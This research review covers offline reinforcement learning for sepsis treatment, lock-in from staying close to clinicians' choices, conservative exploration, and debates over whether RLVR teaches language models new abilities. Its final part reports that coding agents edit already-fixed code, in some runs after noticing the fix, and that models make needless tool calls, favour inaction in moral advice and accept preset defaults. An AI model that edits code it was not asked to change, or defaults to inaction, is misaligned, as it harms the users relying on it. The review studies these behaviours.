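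Results almost certainly from VASSPR appeared in October 2026. Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) describes a trial of 3,959 patients at 13 American hospitals that found no benefit from starting vasopressin early. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports that neither mortality nor the other outcomes improved.

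This is evidence against the claim that a lower threshold for everyone saves lives. It doesn't refute the OVISS rule, which sets no single threshold and responds to each patient's condition hour by hour. But since simply starting earlier didn't help, the rule can only work by picking the right patient or moment. It recommends vasopressin for nearly nine in ten patients, so it can't be very selective about who gets it.

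ARISE FLUIDS (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) tested a different claim by assigning 1,000 patients in emergency departments either to limited fluids with early vasopressors of any kind, or to more fluids with vasopressors later. The early-vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid over 24 hours and started vasopressors about an hour sooner. Both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. By day 90, 16.4% of the early-vasopressor group and 14.4% of the other group had died, a difference that chance could explain. Fluid on the lungs was less common with early vasopressors (0.6% against 5.0%), but staff knew who was in which group and may have reported it unevenly.

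About 17% of patients in each group received vasopressin, so the trial gives no evidence about when to start that drug. It is more relevant to the AI Clinician, which also favoured less fluid and more vasopressor. In the trial, a general shift in that direction did not improve the main outcome. But the claim for the AI Clinician was about doses fitted to each patient, which the trial did not test.

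### Filling in outcomes that nobody recorded

Researchers who can't run a trial often compare policies on a simulated patient built from records. ICU-Sepsis, a widely used benchmark of this kind, grew out of the AI Clinician's methods. It sorts patients into 713 states and offers 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor in each. If clinicians used a combination more than 20 times in a state, the benchmark estimates its effects from the data. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 state-action pairs meet that threshold, so the designers had to invent what happens after the rest.

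Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, examined how much a benchmark's results depend on the effects its simulator assigns to rare actions. By default, a rare action has the average effect of the common actions in the same state. The software can instead make every rare action fatal. Under the default rule, the clinicians' policy and a policy that picks doses at random both have a value of 0.78, meaning that 78% of simulated patients survive, so the benchmark can barely distinguish them. When rare actions are fatal, the clinicians' policy falls to 0.42 and the random policy to 0.01.

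Alif and colleagues propose reporting a range for each policy instead of a single value. An invented case with one decision shows how this works. Dose A saves 75% of patients, dose B saves 65%, and there are too few records of dose C to estimate its effect. Three policies use them differently:

| Policy | C is always fatal | C is as good as the average of A and B | C always works |
|---|---|---|---|
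| 1: A for everyone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2: B for 80%, C for 20% | 52% | 66% | 72% |
| 3: A for 80%, C for 20% | 60% | 74% | 80% |

Policy 1 beats policy 2 whatever C does, because 75% is above policy 2's best possible result. It beats policy 3 only if C isn't much better than the usual doses. Alif and colleagues call the assumption that rare actions are no better than this average "no hidden benefit", and they calculate how wrong it can be before a conclusion no longer holds. Here C could raise policy 3's result by at most 6 points above the middle column, and policy 1 stays ahead only if C adds less than 1 point, about 17% of that maximum.

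They applied the method to policies from 20 learning methods. Among the comparisons where at least one policy used rare actions, the ranges settled 6.6% without any assumption and 46.3% on the assumption that rare actions had no hidden benefit. Half of the conclusions that needed that assumption would fail if rare actions brought 9% of their largest possible hidden benefit.

This assumption puts clinicians at a disadvantage. Their policy takes at least one rare action in nearly 48% of simulated stays, so its value could be as high as about 0.89 (0.42 plus 0.48, with the difference due to rounding). The best policy restricted to common actions scores 0.88. Of 19 policies that the researchers had fixed beforehand, 11 beat the clinicians if rare actions have no hidden benefit, but none do without that assumption. Yet clinicians might choose an unusual dose because they have noticed something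 unusual about the patient.

Two features of the method make the position look worse than it is. First, the benchmark discards rare actions and so loses the survival rate under current clinicians, which a hospital can read directly from its own records. Second, the method doesn't compare policies under the same model, whereas Petrik and colleagues did. If policies 2 and 3 give C to the same 20% of patients, policy 3 is 8 points better whatever effect C has, but the method doesn't settle which is better because their ranges overlap. Petrik and colleagues' approach might settle more than 6.6%.

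The method also assumes that the estimates for common actions are right. When researchers used the true effects from a sepsis simulator, none of the method's 152,237 conclusions was wrong. When they instead estimated the effects from simulated records, about one conclusion in ten was wrong. When they widened the ranges enough to guarantee covering this error, the method settled no comparisons, even with 10,000 recorded stays.

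### What caution can and cannot repair

Pessimism and policy constraints help with the first weakness of the records, the lack of data on rare actions. OVISS used neither. The Bottom Line points out that the OVISS algorithm could choose, without any penalty, actions that clinicians had never taken in a given state.

Neither pessimism nor a policy constraint corrects for records that omit the reasons behind clinicians' choices. Zhao concludes that conservative Q-learning and similar methods "cannot repair unidentified causal effects". In the capillary refill example, a pessimistic agent would compare lower bounds on survival of about 48% with the drug and 67% without it, and would withhold a drug that works. Both options have plenty of records, so the agent would have no reason to be cautious about either.

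Staying close to the clinicians limits how far such an error can move the agent, but it doesn't guarantee results as good as theirs. Suppose the drug instead prevents 10 deaths per 100 patients with slow refill and causes 10 per 100 among the rest. Clinicians who treat 80% of the first group and 20% of the second save a net 3 lives per 100 patients compared with treating nobody. An agent that can't see refill and copies the recorded frequencies treats half of each group and saves no lives on balance, even though its policy is identical to the clinicians' when measured from the records.

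*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) introduces OGSRL, a method with stronger safeguards than earlier ones, which mostly restrict single actions. OGSRL also tries to keep the patient's whole predicted course within the range that the records cover, and adds limits based on medical knowledge of dangerous physiological states. On sepsis records from one American hospital, the paper reports estimated mortality 78% lower than under clinicians' decisions.

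If 20% of patients die under usual care, a 78% reduction would lower that to about 4%. This reduction is estimated from past records, and nobody has observed it. The guard can show only that the records contain similar patients who received similar treatment. It can't show whether patients given less of a drug survived because of the lower dose or because they were less ill. The medical limits could prevent some such errors because they come from outside the data, but only for dangers that somebody has thought to specify. The safeguards make the policy less likely to rely on invented outcomes, but they are not evidence that the gain is as large as estimated.

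When Alif and colleagues used their simulator to build the benchmark without recording which patients had diabetes, 44% of its supposedly settled comparisons were wrong, compared with 7.5% with full information. Hiding blood glucose as well lowered the figure to 10%, so the error rate doesn't simply grow with the number of missing facts, and a designer can't easily predict it.

Records can still be useful before anyone changes a patient's treatment. Zhao suggests using them to discard policies with too little support and to find promising ones. The promising policies can then run silently, making recommendations that nobody acts on, before a controlled trial. A gain predicted from ordinary records alone gives an agent a reason to propose such a trial, but only a weak reason to change treatment on its own.

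Hospitals can also produce records better suited to the question. In a design like VASSPR's, the hospital recommends a low or high threshold depending on the month, regardless of how sick a particular patient looks. An agent can then test the two recommendations fairly by comparing all the patients from low-threshold months with all those from high-threshold months, even if no one records why clinicians followed or ignored the recommendations.

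## How closeness to the incumbent preserves its errors

A trial like VASSPR may show a hospital that its usual treatment is the wrong one, but an agent whose training keeps it close to that treatment can go on choosing it. If nobody runs a trial, an agent that rarely departs from usual practice may never produce the evidence that would expose the mistake. In both cases the incumbent's error persists, which is called lock-in. A better training rule can correct the error only in the first case, where the data already show it.

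### When the data already show the error

Suppose clinicians choose between a treatment that always works, with a value of 1, and one that never works, with a value of 0. They give the good one to 10% of patients and the useless one to 90%. An agent trained with a KL penalty multiplies the clinicians' probabilities by $e^{Q/\tau}$ and rescales them, as an earlier section derived, so it chooses the good treatment with probability

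$$\pi(\text{good})=\frac{0.1\,e^{1/\tau}}{0.1\,e^{1/\tau}+0.9}$$

The table gives the result for several temperatures, and for clinicians who use the good treatment even less often:

| Temperature $\tau$ | Clinicians choose it 10% of the time | Clinicians choose it 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 36% |
| 0.1 | over 99% | over 99% |

More records don't change these shares. A rule based on counts, such as SPIBB, instead gives everyone the good treatment once both treatments have enough records. A very low temperature would do the same, but it would also mean trusting actions with few records.

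Retraining corrects the error slowly. Suppose the hospital retrains the agent every year at a temperature of 1, using last year's policy as the reference. Each round multiplies the odds of choosing the good treatment by $e$, so the agent chooses it 23%, 45%, 69% and then 86% of the time. Over those four years, about 44% of patients get the useless treatment, although the right answer was clear from the data before the first round.

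### When nobody has the evidence

An agent that stays close to the incumbent gathers new data much like the old data. Suppose the incumbent takes a promising action 1% of the time in a certain situation, and the agent needs 20 records of that action before it trusts an estimate. At that rate, collecting them takes 2,000 decisions on average, or about 2,800 for a 95% chance of having enough. If the situation comes up ten times a week, 2,000 decisions take nearly four years. If the probability were 0.1%, collecting the 20 records would take 38 years on average. If the incumbent never takes the action, the agent never collects any records of it, because the KL formula leaves a probability of zero at zero.

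Early bad luck can make the wait longer. If the first few results make the action look half a point worse than the usual one, an agent with a temperature of 0.25 cuts the probability of choosing it from 1% to 0.14%. Collecting another 20 records of the action would then take almost 15,000 decisions. Underestimates can last much longer than overestimates, because an agent that overestimates an action tries it more often and tends to correct its estimate when it sees the results.

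Count-based rules don't solve this problem. Strict SPIBB keeps taking the rare action 1% of the time, so evidence about it accumulates as slowly as before. An agent that always picks the action with the highest lower bound on value stops taking the rare action altogether. This is one reason Ni and colleagues want offline training to produce an agent that can still explore.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a similar result for simplified language models that learn from a checker that marks whole answers right or wrong. If the model starts with probability $\alpha$ of giving the right answer, the number of checked answers it needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$. A model that can only guess between two options at each of 20 steps has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting the whole answer right. If the checker instead marks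 every step, the number needed grows with the number of steps times the number of options, which is only 40 in this example. The model learns much sooner because it can learn from partly correct answers.

### Giving good records more weight

One remedy for known errors is to change how much each record counts in training. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023) applies this to data that mix good and bad behaviour. In the example of the two treatments, a designer could count every record of the good treatment nine times, so that the reference policy appears to use each treatment half the time. At a temperature of 1, the agent would then choose the good treatment 73% of the time instead of 23%.

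Weighting the records makes estimates less precise. If 100 records each count nine times and 900 count once, the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to 360. Weighting can also favour actions that succeeded by luck. Suppose a safe treatment always scores 0.5, while a risky one scores 1 for 30% of patients and 0 for the rest. If the designer kept only the best results, every remaining record would show the risky treatment, which is worse on average. A treatment may also look better than it is because the patients who received it were less ill to begin with. Weighting also cannot help with an action that is missing from the records.

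### Exploring within a budget

To find undiscovered errors, an agent has to try something new, and its designers can limit how much this costs. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to be more than 10% behind its usual revenue at any time. In each round $s$, the agent chooses an option $I_s$ with expected reward $\mu_{I_s}$. The existing website has expected reward $\mu_0$, and the agent must satisfy

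$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \qquad\text{for every round } t$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of revenue the company is willing to risk. The left side minus the right side is the agent's budget. Every round with the existing website adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it, and a trial of a worthless option uses up $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$. With $\alpha=0.1$, nine ordinary rounds pay for one such trial.

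The agent can therefore collect 20 records of an untested option in 200 rounds, even if the option is worthless. At $\alpha=0.01$ this takes 2,000 rounds, the same number as for the agent that tried the action 1% of the time. An option that yields more than $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$ adds to the budget, so the rewards from good options soon allow further tests of them.

The agent doesn't know the true rewards, so the paper's algorithm, Conservative UCB, works with confidence intervals:

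1. Find the option with the highest plausible reward.
2. Calculate the lowest plausible budget after trying that option.
3. Try it if this budget is at least zero. Otherwise, use the existing website.

Conservative UCB uses optimistic estimates to choose what to test, then pessimistic estimates to check that the test would stay within the budget. A simpler method is to use the existing website until the budget can cover any losses from later learning. Wu and colleagues prove that this simpler method multiplies the worst-case loss relative to the best option by a factor that grows as $\alpha$ shrinks. Conservative UCB only adds a term to that loss, and they show that some added loss of this kind is unavoidable.

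*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the idea to decisions over many steps. It notes that no learning algorithm can guarantee that its actual rewards never fall behind the baseline's, because any first departure from the baseline might turn out badly. A designer therefore has to accept some risk of loss for the algorithm to learn anything.

The constraint protects the total reward, not each person affected. A company can reasonably offset one lost sale against nine others, but in a hospital the same rule would let good results for nine patients offset a useless treatment of the tenth. Wu and colleagues also assume that every option has an expected reward between 0 and 1, so a trial can't lose more than one round's reward. The budget doesn't cover rare disasters with much larger losses.

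### Loosening the constraint over time

A designer can also start with a strong constraint and relax it as the agent gains experience. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, tested this on simulated robots that first learned from records and then practised for 400,000 steps without access to the old records. Robots in this position often get much worse before they get better. ANCHOR penalises KL divergence from the policy learned offline, with a weight that falls in a straight line to zero:

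$$\beta_t=\beta_0\,\max\left(1-\frac{t}{T_{\text{KL}}},\,0\right)$$

Here $t$ counts steps of practice, $\beta_0$ is the starting weight, and $T_{\text{KL}}$ is the step at which the penalty ends, between 40,000 and 160,000 in the main tests. The weight has the same role as the temperature in the two-treatment example. If the weight started at 1 and the agent knew the true values, the ideal policy would choose the good treatment 23% of the time at first, 86% three-quarters of the way through the schedule, and always at the end.

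ANCHOR starts from a policy trained with conservative Q-learning and keeps little or none of that method's pessimism during practice. The table gives averages over six tasks. The early fall is the drop from a robot's starting success rate to its lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps.

| Method | Success at the start | Early fall (percentage points) | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 45.7% | 11.7 | 95.7% |
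| WSRL, which drops the constraint after a short warm-up | 45.0% | 36.7 | 84.2% |
| Conservative Q-learning throughout | 41.3% | 38.5 | 61.7% |

Cho and colleagues also compared ANCHOR with versions that kept the penalty fixed or never used it. Without a penalty, performance collapsed early in all three tasks they examined. A fixed penalty reduced this early fall but could limit later improvement, especially when the starting policy was weak. These results support a temporary penalty, but ANCHOR's margins over other methods may be inflated because the researchers chose its settings separately for each task from 18 combinations, while most rival methods used settings from earlier work.

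They also derive a bound on regret, the total reward lost relative to the best policy:

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;T_1\Delta \;+\; C\sum_{t=1}^{T_1}\sqrt{\delta_t}\;+\;R(T_2)$$

The penalty applies for the first $T_1$ steps. Here $\Delta$ is how far the old policy falls short of the best one, $\delta_t$ is the limit on the KL divergence at step $t$, $C$ is a constant, and $R(T_2)$ is the regret from ordinary learning over the remaining $T_2$ steps. Staying close to the old policy adds about $\Delta$ to the regret at each step, which is small if the old policy is nearly the best and large if it is poor. The bound assumes that small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the situations the agent reaches. That assumption failed for the insulin controller in an earlier section.

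ANCHOR works best when the old policy does something worth preserving. In one extra task, where a robotic hand had to move an object, the starting policy almost never succeeded and no method made progress. In a larger maze, ANCHOR finished below its starting performance. Relaxing the penalty lets the agent act on new evidence but doesn't make it look for that evidence. The schedule also depends on the number of steps rather than what the agent has learned, so the penalty may disappear before the agent has any record of a promising action. Cho and colleagues suggest that future versions could adjust the penalty based on the agent's experience.

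### Whether language models learn anything new

Training can lock in a model's errors even without a penalty for moving away from the original model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a question, an automatic checker marks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The model learns only from answers it can already produce, so its initial tendencies limit what it can discover. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about how strict this limit is.

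The usual measure is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct is $1-(1-p)^k$. Pass@k shows how reliable the model is when $k$ is one, and which questions it can solve at all when $k$ is in the hundreds.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that trained models did better than their base models on the first attempt but worse when given many attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of one set of problems than its trained version. Yue and colleagues conclude that training mostly reweights reasoning that the base model can already produce. In one test, they added a small KL penalty, which keeps the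 trained model close to the base model. First-attempt accuracy stayed about the same, but the share of problems solved within 128 attempts fell sharply, so the penalty did not preserve the range of problems the base model could solve.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared trained models with their base models question by question, often with thousands of attempts at each. Out of 3,404 questions, one trained model gained 48 that its base model never solved and lost 175 that the base model had solved. Every trained model they tested lost more questions than it gained. The trained models were still more useful in practice. On a hard graph-colouring task, for example, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, though both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.

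*What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly reports that training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's first-attempt accuracy by about 2 percentage points, but that the base model solved more problems than the trained one when each had 64 attempts.

Some of the dispute is about what counts as a solution. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that base models often reach correct answers through bad reasoning. When they counted an answer only if another model also judged the reasoning correct, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But lucky answers can't explain all of the base models' successes. Yue and colleagues read a base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest questions it had solved in one test set, and found at least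 one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a model can rarely pass all the tests by guessing.

Researchers also use different standards for what counts as a new ability. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small model through 13 stages of training. The share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They call this reweighting, partly because the model became no better at recognising reasoning mistakes. Others would count the newly solved problems as an expansion of the model's abilities.

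### When training goes beyond the base model

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the losses. Training typically uses about eight attempts per question. If one of the eight succeeds, the model can probably already solve the question almost every time it is given 256 attempts. More training on that question can't extend what the model can solve, but it can still push out other ways of reasoning. They found that a 7-billion-parameter model learned to solve some problems it had failed 256 times before training, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

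They then trained the model only on questions it had failed in all eight attempts. On harder tests, the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose above the base model's. A refined method that concentrates on such questions matched or slightly beat the base model on three test sets at 256 attempts. On a fourth, it solved 63% of the problems and the base model solved 53%, but that set has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of three.

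A run of failures doesn't prove that a base model could never find the answer. If its success rate is one in 1,000, it will still fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence of new behaviour. The base model had to write programs in an invented puzzle language that it could not have seen before. It failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems, so its success rate was probably below one in 4,000.

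Sun and colleagues made no progress when they rewarded a model only for complete solutions, because it produced none. They then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This alone produced almost no complete solutions, but when they switched back to rewarding only complete ones, the model improved abruptly after about 450 steps and went on to solve nearly all the problems. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model initially gave the desired output only 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only complete success did not improve this rate, but more detailed rewards raised it to nearly 50%.

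A simple pass-or-fail reward may sometimes be enough if the model hasn't already studied the solutions. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that when a model had first learned to imitate correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly changed how often it gave answers it could already produce. Without that first step, the model improved whether it had one attempt or 32.

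The evidence conflicts on whether longer training helps. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training can widen it. But Chen and colleagues found that most newly solved problems appeared early and that losses then accumulated. Wu, Xuan and colleagues also saw gains on two test sets partway through training, but these had become losses by the end. Most of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how much a larger model can discover.

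Another way past the limit is to give the model examples it couldn't have produced. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identified problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts and had a teacher supply worked solutions to 20 of them. They then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning and repeated the process for three rounds. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. A few worked solutions were enough, but a teacher with the same blind spots as the model could not have supplied them.

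## Whether current AI agents act too much or too little

Whether an agent should hold back or act by default depends on which mistakes it already makes. A stronger preference for the status quo would help an agent that interferes with things that work, but it would worsen one that already fails to act when it should. Recent tests of agents built on language models have found both tendencies, sometimes in closely related models.

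### Bugs that somebody has already fixed

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested how coding agents handle out-of-date bug reports. Their test, FixedBench, uses 200 reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real problems in Python software. They applied the developers' fix to each program, then gave the agent the report as if the bug were still there. The agent could add tests or edit comments and documentation, but any change to the working code counted as a mistake.

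Agents using five different models made unneeded edits in 35% to 65% of cases, even though they could run the software and the latest entry in its change history was the fix itself.

The researchers then gave two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, four versions of the instructions. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
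|---|---|---|
| The bug report and nothing else | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first; if it isn't there, say so and change nothing, otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The improvement came from adding that they could stop if the bug was gone. Another model labelled Sonnet's runs by what happened in them. By those labels, Sonnet acknowledged the existing fix about equally often under the last two instructions (79.5% and 81.0% of runs). If the labels are right, Sonnet found that the bug was gone and edited the code anyway in at least 14% of runs under the third instruction. But about a fifth of the labels that Gloaguen and colleagues checked by hand were wrong.

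Checking the change history still matters. Under the plain instruction, Sonnet looked at the history in 64% of the runs where it left the code alone and in 31% of the runs where it didn't. When the researchers removed the history and left Sonnet to set up the software itself, its rate of correct restraint fell from 65% to 50%. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason raised its rate of correct restraint by only about 4 percentage points, which could be chance.

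### Why telling agents to hold back is a trade-off

The instruction that worked best on fixed code has a cost. In a second test, the researchers replaced the correct fix with a faulty one from a weaker model, so the agent did need to change the code. This test used 150 programs:

| | Sonnet 4.6, report only | Sonnet 4.6, told it may stop | GPT-5.4 mini, report only | GPT-5.4 mini, told it may stop |
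|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code: rightly left alone | 65.0% | 80.5% | 60.5% | 88.5% |
| Half-fixed code: wrongly left alone | 70.7% | 81.3% | 77.3% | 93.6% |
| Half-fixed code: bug resolved | 8.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 2.9% |

The instruction made both models less willing to edit, whether or not the code needed it. To do better on both kinds of code, an agent would have to get better at telling them apart, which these agents did badly. With only the bug report, Sonnet edited 35% of the fixed programs and 29% of the half-fixed ones, so its edits were no sign that a program needed one. The half-fixed programs were a harder set, because a weaker model had already failed on them, but the agents did far better on the same bugs when nobody had tried to fix them, with Sonnet resolving 27%.

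Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For every 100 stale reports, it prevents about 16 unneeded edits by Sonnet. For every 100 half-fixed programs, it also prevents about 3 needed repairs, though that difference is small enough to be chance. If the two situations are equally common, the instruction is worth using unless a missed repair is about six times as harmful as an unneeded edit. It might well be that harmful if the agent reports that the bug is gone and nobody looks again. On bugs that nobody had touched, the instruction did no measurable harm.

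### How much unneeded code agents write

FixedBench measures whether an agent should have started editing at all. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied how much agents change when a task does require edits. They analysed 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They split each agent's changes into blocks, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

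On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.3 times as many lines as the developer who originally fixed the bug. But most of the extra edits were new tests (61%) or documentation (13%), which a reviewer might welcome. On average, 11% of the blocks of code in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% for developers on the same tasks. Eleven models left less unneeded code than developers, and the three that left more were all versions of Gemini Flash. On a set of longer tasks, the averages were about 20% for agents and 21% for developers.

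The comparison with developers depends on the definition of "unneeded". Tests don't cover everything a program should do, and 89% of the unneeded blocks that the researchers probed changed the program's behaviour. They therefore tried a second check, which also counts a block as needed if its effect matches that of the developer's patch. On SWE-bench Verified, this moved agents from 2.3 percentage points better than developers to 4.5 points worse. However, the second check uses the developer's patch as its standard, so it is bound to favour developers.

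Goel and colleagues also tried removing the unneeded code afterwards, and found a trade-off similar to the one in FixedBench. Automatic pruning, using only tests the agent could see, found 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed. About 11% of the pruned patches no longer solved the task. When the agent reviewed its own changes, it made fewer wrong cuts but found only 36% of the unneeded code.

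Together, the two studies suggest that coding agents are worse at deciding whether to act than at limiting what they do when they have good reason to act. But the second study included only successful patches, so it doesn't measure how much needless code agents write when they fail.

### Needless tool calls and restless groups

Agents also act too soon when a request leaves out something they need. *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on requests where using a tool was only sometimes the right response. In one example, a user asked for a song to be played on Spotify without naming the song or the device, and the model called Spotify when it should have asked for those details. All six models were much better at recognising when to call a tool than when not to, and their overall accuracy was only 55% to 70%.

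The researchers looked for the cause inside the models. They identified patterns of internal activity that go with calling a tool and others that go with asking for information. If $m$ is the average strength of the first group minus that of the second, they model the probability of a call as

$$P(\text{call}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta m+\beta_0)}}$$

If only the balance between the two groups of patterns mattered, $\beta_0$ would be zero and a model would call the tool half the time when the groups were equally strong. $\beta_0$ was positive in all six models, so they leaned towards calling even at that point. The balance point depends partly on which patterns are averaged, so the estimate alone is weak evidence of a built-in bias. Shi and colleagues then changed the models' internal activity to cancel the offset. In five of the six, accuracy rose by 4 to 17 percentage points on requests that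 needed no call, with little loss on requests that needed one. This confirms that these patterns influence the decision, although a push towards asking would probably reduce needless calls whatever their cause.

A different form of excessive action appears when several agents have to coordinate. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) had groups of models play a guessing game that groups of people had played in an earlier experiment. Each player picks a number without seeing the others' choices, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns whether the total was too high or too low, and in half the games they also learn by how much.

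Suppose three players are 30 too high in total. If each of them lowers their number by 30, the group ends up 60 too low. On average, groups of people corrected about 77% of the error each round, while groups of models changed their total by about 139% of it and so overshot. Some people also kept the same number for a whole game, which made the task easier for everyone else. In the largest groups, 19% of people did this, but no model ever did. When they knew the exact error, groups of two or three people needed 4.3 rounds on average, while groups of two or three copies of a single model needed between 5.0 and 11.3. But when the feedback was only "too high" or "too low", the small groups of models were faster than the people.

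### The injured deer

Tests of moral advice mostly find the opposite error, omission bias, which is the tendency to favour inaction whatever the outcome. Researchers test for it by describing the same dilemma in two ways, so that inaction leads to a different outcome in each. Counting how often a model recommends doing nothing isn't enough, because doing nothing may be the better choice.

In one example, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured in the road. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely.

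| | The friend is waiting for instructions | The friend is about to kill the deer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will you have your friend do it? | Will you stop your friend? |
| Answer "yes" | The deer dies quickly | The deer goes on suffering |
| Answer "no" | The deer goes on suffering | The deer dies quickly |

Someone who thinks a quick death is better should answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Someone who thinks the deer should live should answer no and then yes. Answering no to both counts as omission bias, because the two answers lead to opposite outcomes and have only inaction in common. Answering yes to both counts as action bias. Like Ritov and Baron's experiments with people, the test separates a preference for doing nothing from a preference for the current state of the world, in this case a living deer.

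*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models endorsed inaction more often than people did. In the first study, 285 Americans and several models responded to 22 dilemmas. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), 13 of these were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing, and the models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The result held in a second study and in a third that used everyday problems from an internet forum.

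The second study also found that most models, unlike people, tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. This complicates the deer test, where "no" always means inaction, because a model that simply tends to say "no" would look as if it preferred to do nothing.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test, OMIT, with 218 pairs of questions like those about the deer. The rate of omission bias ranged from 6% to 55% across the eight models in the main test. The researchers added five more models later, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. The table gives the results for six of the thirteen:

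| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |

In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. But Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias in the main test and the highest rate of action bias, so a model with little omission bias can still be affected by the wording.

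These rates probably overstate how often the problem arises in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which models playing different moral philosophers disagreed. The average rate for the eight main models was 30% on these dilemmas, but 17% on dilemmas drawn at random from the full pool. The models also had to answer yes or no without any reasoning.

Letting the models reason step by step cut their average rate of omission bias from 30% to 14%. Only about half of this reduction came from more consistent answers. The rest came from models answering "yes" to both questions more often, 14% of the time instead of 6%. But omission bias rose to 57% when the models gave a tentative answer and then imagined the same situation with the default reversed, perhaps because they went on to defend their first answer.

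### Following a preset option or an earlier choice

An agent can also stick with the status quo because someone has labelled an option as the default. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, adapted a game in which players choose between baskets of hidden prizes. In the version with defaults, players lost 2 points for each item they looked at. In half of these games, the player could accept a preset basket, the one containing the most prizes, or decline it and choose freely.

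| Average points | No default | Default offered |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| o3-mini | 158.9 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.3 | 179.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 143.0 | 179.5 |

The four models' scores differed by up to 20 points without the default but were identical with it, as one would expect if they accepted the preset basket every time. The basket was good enough that accepting it gained the models, with no effort, most of the difference between choosing at random (150 points) and playing perfectly (about 184).

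A model may accept a poor default as readily as a good one. Cherep (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* that defaults, suggestions and other cues changed models' choices much more than people's, sometimes leading to better payoffs and sometimes to worse ones. Some newer reasoning models were about as sensitive as people, but not consistently, and they needed far more computation. If a designer tells such an agent to prefer the default, whoever sets the default may in effect be making the decision.

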